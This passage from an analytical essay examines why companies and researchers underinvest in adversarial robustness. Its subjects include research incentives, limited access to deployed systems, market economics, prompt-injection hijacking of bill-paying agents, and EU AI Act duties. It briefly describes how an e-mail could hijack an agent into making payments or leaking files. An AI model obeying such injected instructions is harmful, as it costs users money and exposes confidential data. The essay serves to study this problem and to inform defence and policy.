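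Rando and colleagues also present the opposing view that progress looks slow because researchers have finally turned to real security problems. That view counts against the explanation that academic rewards keep researchers away from messy systems, since many now study jailbreaks and prompt injection. The explanation better fits the earlier years, when research focused on image models.

There is good data on what researchers chose to study. Apruzzese and colleagues found that 80% of the 88 papers used standard benchmarks in their experiments, 63% dealt with computer vision, and only 20% considered real systems. These figures don't show why researchers made those choices. They might use benchmarks because reviewers prefer them, or because benchmarks are free and easy to download. *Ares* (2022) attributes the low effort to unconvincing threat models and a lack of tools for studying attackers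 and defenders who respond to each other, though it also offers such a tool. Showing that academic rewards matter would require comparing how reviewers treat studies of products and studies of benchmarks.

Small tests can still be useful, though. Rando and his co-authors, who include Carlini, recommend well-defined small problems for scientific understanding and realistic attacks for exposing a danger. Carlini had urged colleagues to attack real systems in a 2021 talk. The group wants each paper to state which of the two aims it has.

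### Access to deployed systems

Many systems are hard for outsiders to test. Apruzzese and colleagues call some of them, including Facebook's spam filter, "invisible" because they give users little direct feedback. Carlini listed similar obstacles to attacking a content filter: the attacker can make few queries and doesn't know the network or how images are processed before they reach it. For malware detectors, he expected attackers to get almost no queries.

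Outsiders may learn little even from a successful attack. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack in which small changes to characters made Google Translate produce wrong translations. The researchers couldn't determine whether the fault was in the model or in the software that prepares the text. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that companies reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses, answer researchers' requests and publish rough diagrams of their systems. Companies could do all of this without releasing the model.

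Language models offer a rough test of how much access matters. Anyone can pay to query a leading commercial model, and research on jailbreaks and prompt injection has grown rapidly. But these models also became popular and important over the same period, which would have attracted researchers anyway. Some older products were also easy to obtain, such as Chrome's phishing filter, which was on millions of laptops, yet few people published attacks on it.

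Lack of access to deployed systems is a better-supported explanation for the shortage of published studies than most, because researchers have documented the obstacles in detail. Data on attacks is even harder to get than access to the systems, since companies can rarely share their customers' e-mails. But lack of access can't explain why companies leave their own models unprotected. At most, it deprives them of outside research that would have shown them what to fix.

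### Who can act and who pays

In a language-model product, one organisation usually trains the model, another connects it to tools and data, and a third may use the result. *A2AS* (2025) notes that a company using somebody else's model can't benefit from defences that require retraining it. The model's developer can retrain it, but doesn't know which files and accounts each customer will connect. The paper promotes its own defence, which is a reason for caution about its criticism of others, but this limitation is real. Defences built around the model, such as CaMeL, avoid it.

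Responsibility is also divided inside companies. Gupta and Dasgupta propose that software developers clean the inputs, network and IT staff protect the connections and servers, and data scientists test the model. The plan is sensible, but they offer no evidence that companies that adopt it suffer fewer attacks. The interview studies show that responsibility is often unclear.

Buyers may also be unable to tell a robust product from a fragile one. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how this kind of problem can affect the market for used cars. If buyers can't recognise a good car, they won't pay extra for it, so sellers have little reason to offer one. A company that spends money on robustness could face the same problem. Owners of the cars in the road-sign tests, for example, can't tell which model was fooled. Some AI developers publish attack success rates, but to interpret them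 a buyer would need to know how strong the attacks were.

The company also doesn't always pay for all the damage. In the invented example, suppose each attack does $100 of harm, of which the company bears $10 and its customers bear $90. The robust filter would cost the company $10,000 a month and save it only $3,000, so it keeps the ordinary filter. That decision is rational for the company, but the robust filter would have prevented $30,000 of harm in total, so people are $20,000 a month worse off overall.

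The economic arguments about buyers and about harm to others are plausible, but none of the studies here measures how much robustness buyers can detect or how victims and companies share the losses.

### Agents that spend money or send data

An agent with access to a bank account changes both the effort an attack takes and what the attacker can gain. The attacker may need only to send an e-mail, without computing gradients or knowing anything about the model, and one success could be worth thousands of dollars.

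In another invented example, an agent handles 10,000 office tasks a month, including paying bills. A defence makes it fail on an additional 5% of them, and each failure costs $5 in employee time, or $2,500 a month in total. If a hijacked payment costs the company $5,000, the defence pays for itself by preventing one every two months. The company could also let the agent pay only known accounts and require a person to approve any new one. That might prevent most of the losses for less money, but it wouldn't stop the agent from sending out confidential files.

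Existing defences can make agents slower and less useful. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 of them and found that 33 require extra computation, with 18 relying heavily on an additional language model. It also found that 34 can't handle tasks where the user tells the agent to follow directions from another source, such as the payment instructions on a bill. A company that bought an agent for such tasks might reasonably refuse these defences.

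Laboratory results show that agents can be hijacked, and the argument that agents make protection worthwhile is strong in principle, but there is no good evidence of actual losses. The best-documented weaknesses in commercial assistants, those in Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's Q, had no known victims. Most companies can therefore only guess at the benefit of a defence, while its drawbacks appear as soon as they switch it on. Companies may find leaked data even easier to neglect, because much of the harm could fall on the people the data describes.

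### Legal duties in 2026

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, with measures against poisoned data, poisoned models and adversarial examples. But Lewis Silkin, a law firm, notes that the measures need only suit the risks and circumstances, and that companies must address the listed weaknesses only "where appropriate". A company could therefore argue that a robust model would cost more than it is worth.

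The article also doesn't apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit checks and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices and lifts. The areas it lists don't include ordinary spam and phishing filters, which face many of the recorded attacks.

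One reason for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a company which follows the official standards will be presumed to comply with the law. The standards could therefore matter more than the wording of Article 15. Companies would have a strong reason to pay for tests by attackers who adapt to the defence if the standards require them, but a weak test might be enough if the standards require only a report. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from a German research institute, includes a yes-or-no item on whether the company has completed and recorded its robustness tests, and the designers of many broken defences could have answered yes to it.

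Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models, and hope their work will inform the standards and measurement methods. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they mainly bought time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so she isn't calling for stricter robustness rules.

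In 2026, companies must already tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and disclose deepfakes, but a buyer can't learn from either disclosure how easily an attacker could fool the product. Developers of general-purpose models have further obligations, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office can now also inspect certain systems and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. These powers give the largest developers more reason to worry about security than a small company that only uses their models.

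Liability could have a more direct effect than a general duty to be robust. If a court made the payment company in the invented example compensate its customers, each attack would cost it $100 instead of $10, and the robust filter would be worth buying. But customers would first have to discover the attack and show that the company was responsible, which is difficult when even the company may not have noticed it.

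The EU AI Act's transition rules may discourage some improvements. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities face a stricter rule. A company could launch a fragile system in 2027 and stay outside the Act by avoiding any repair large enough to count as a significant design change.
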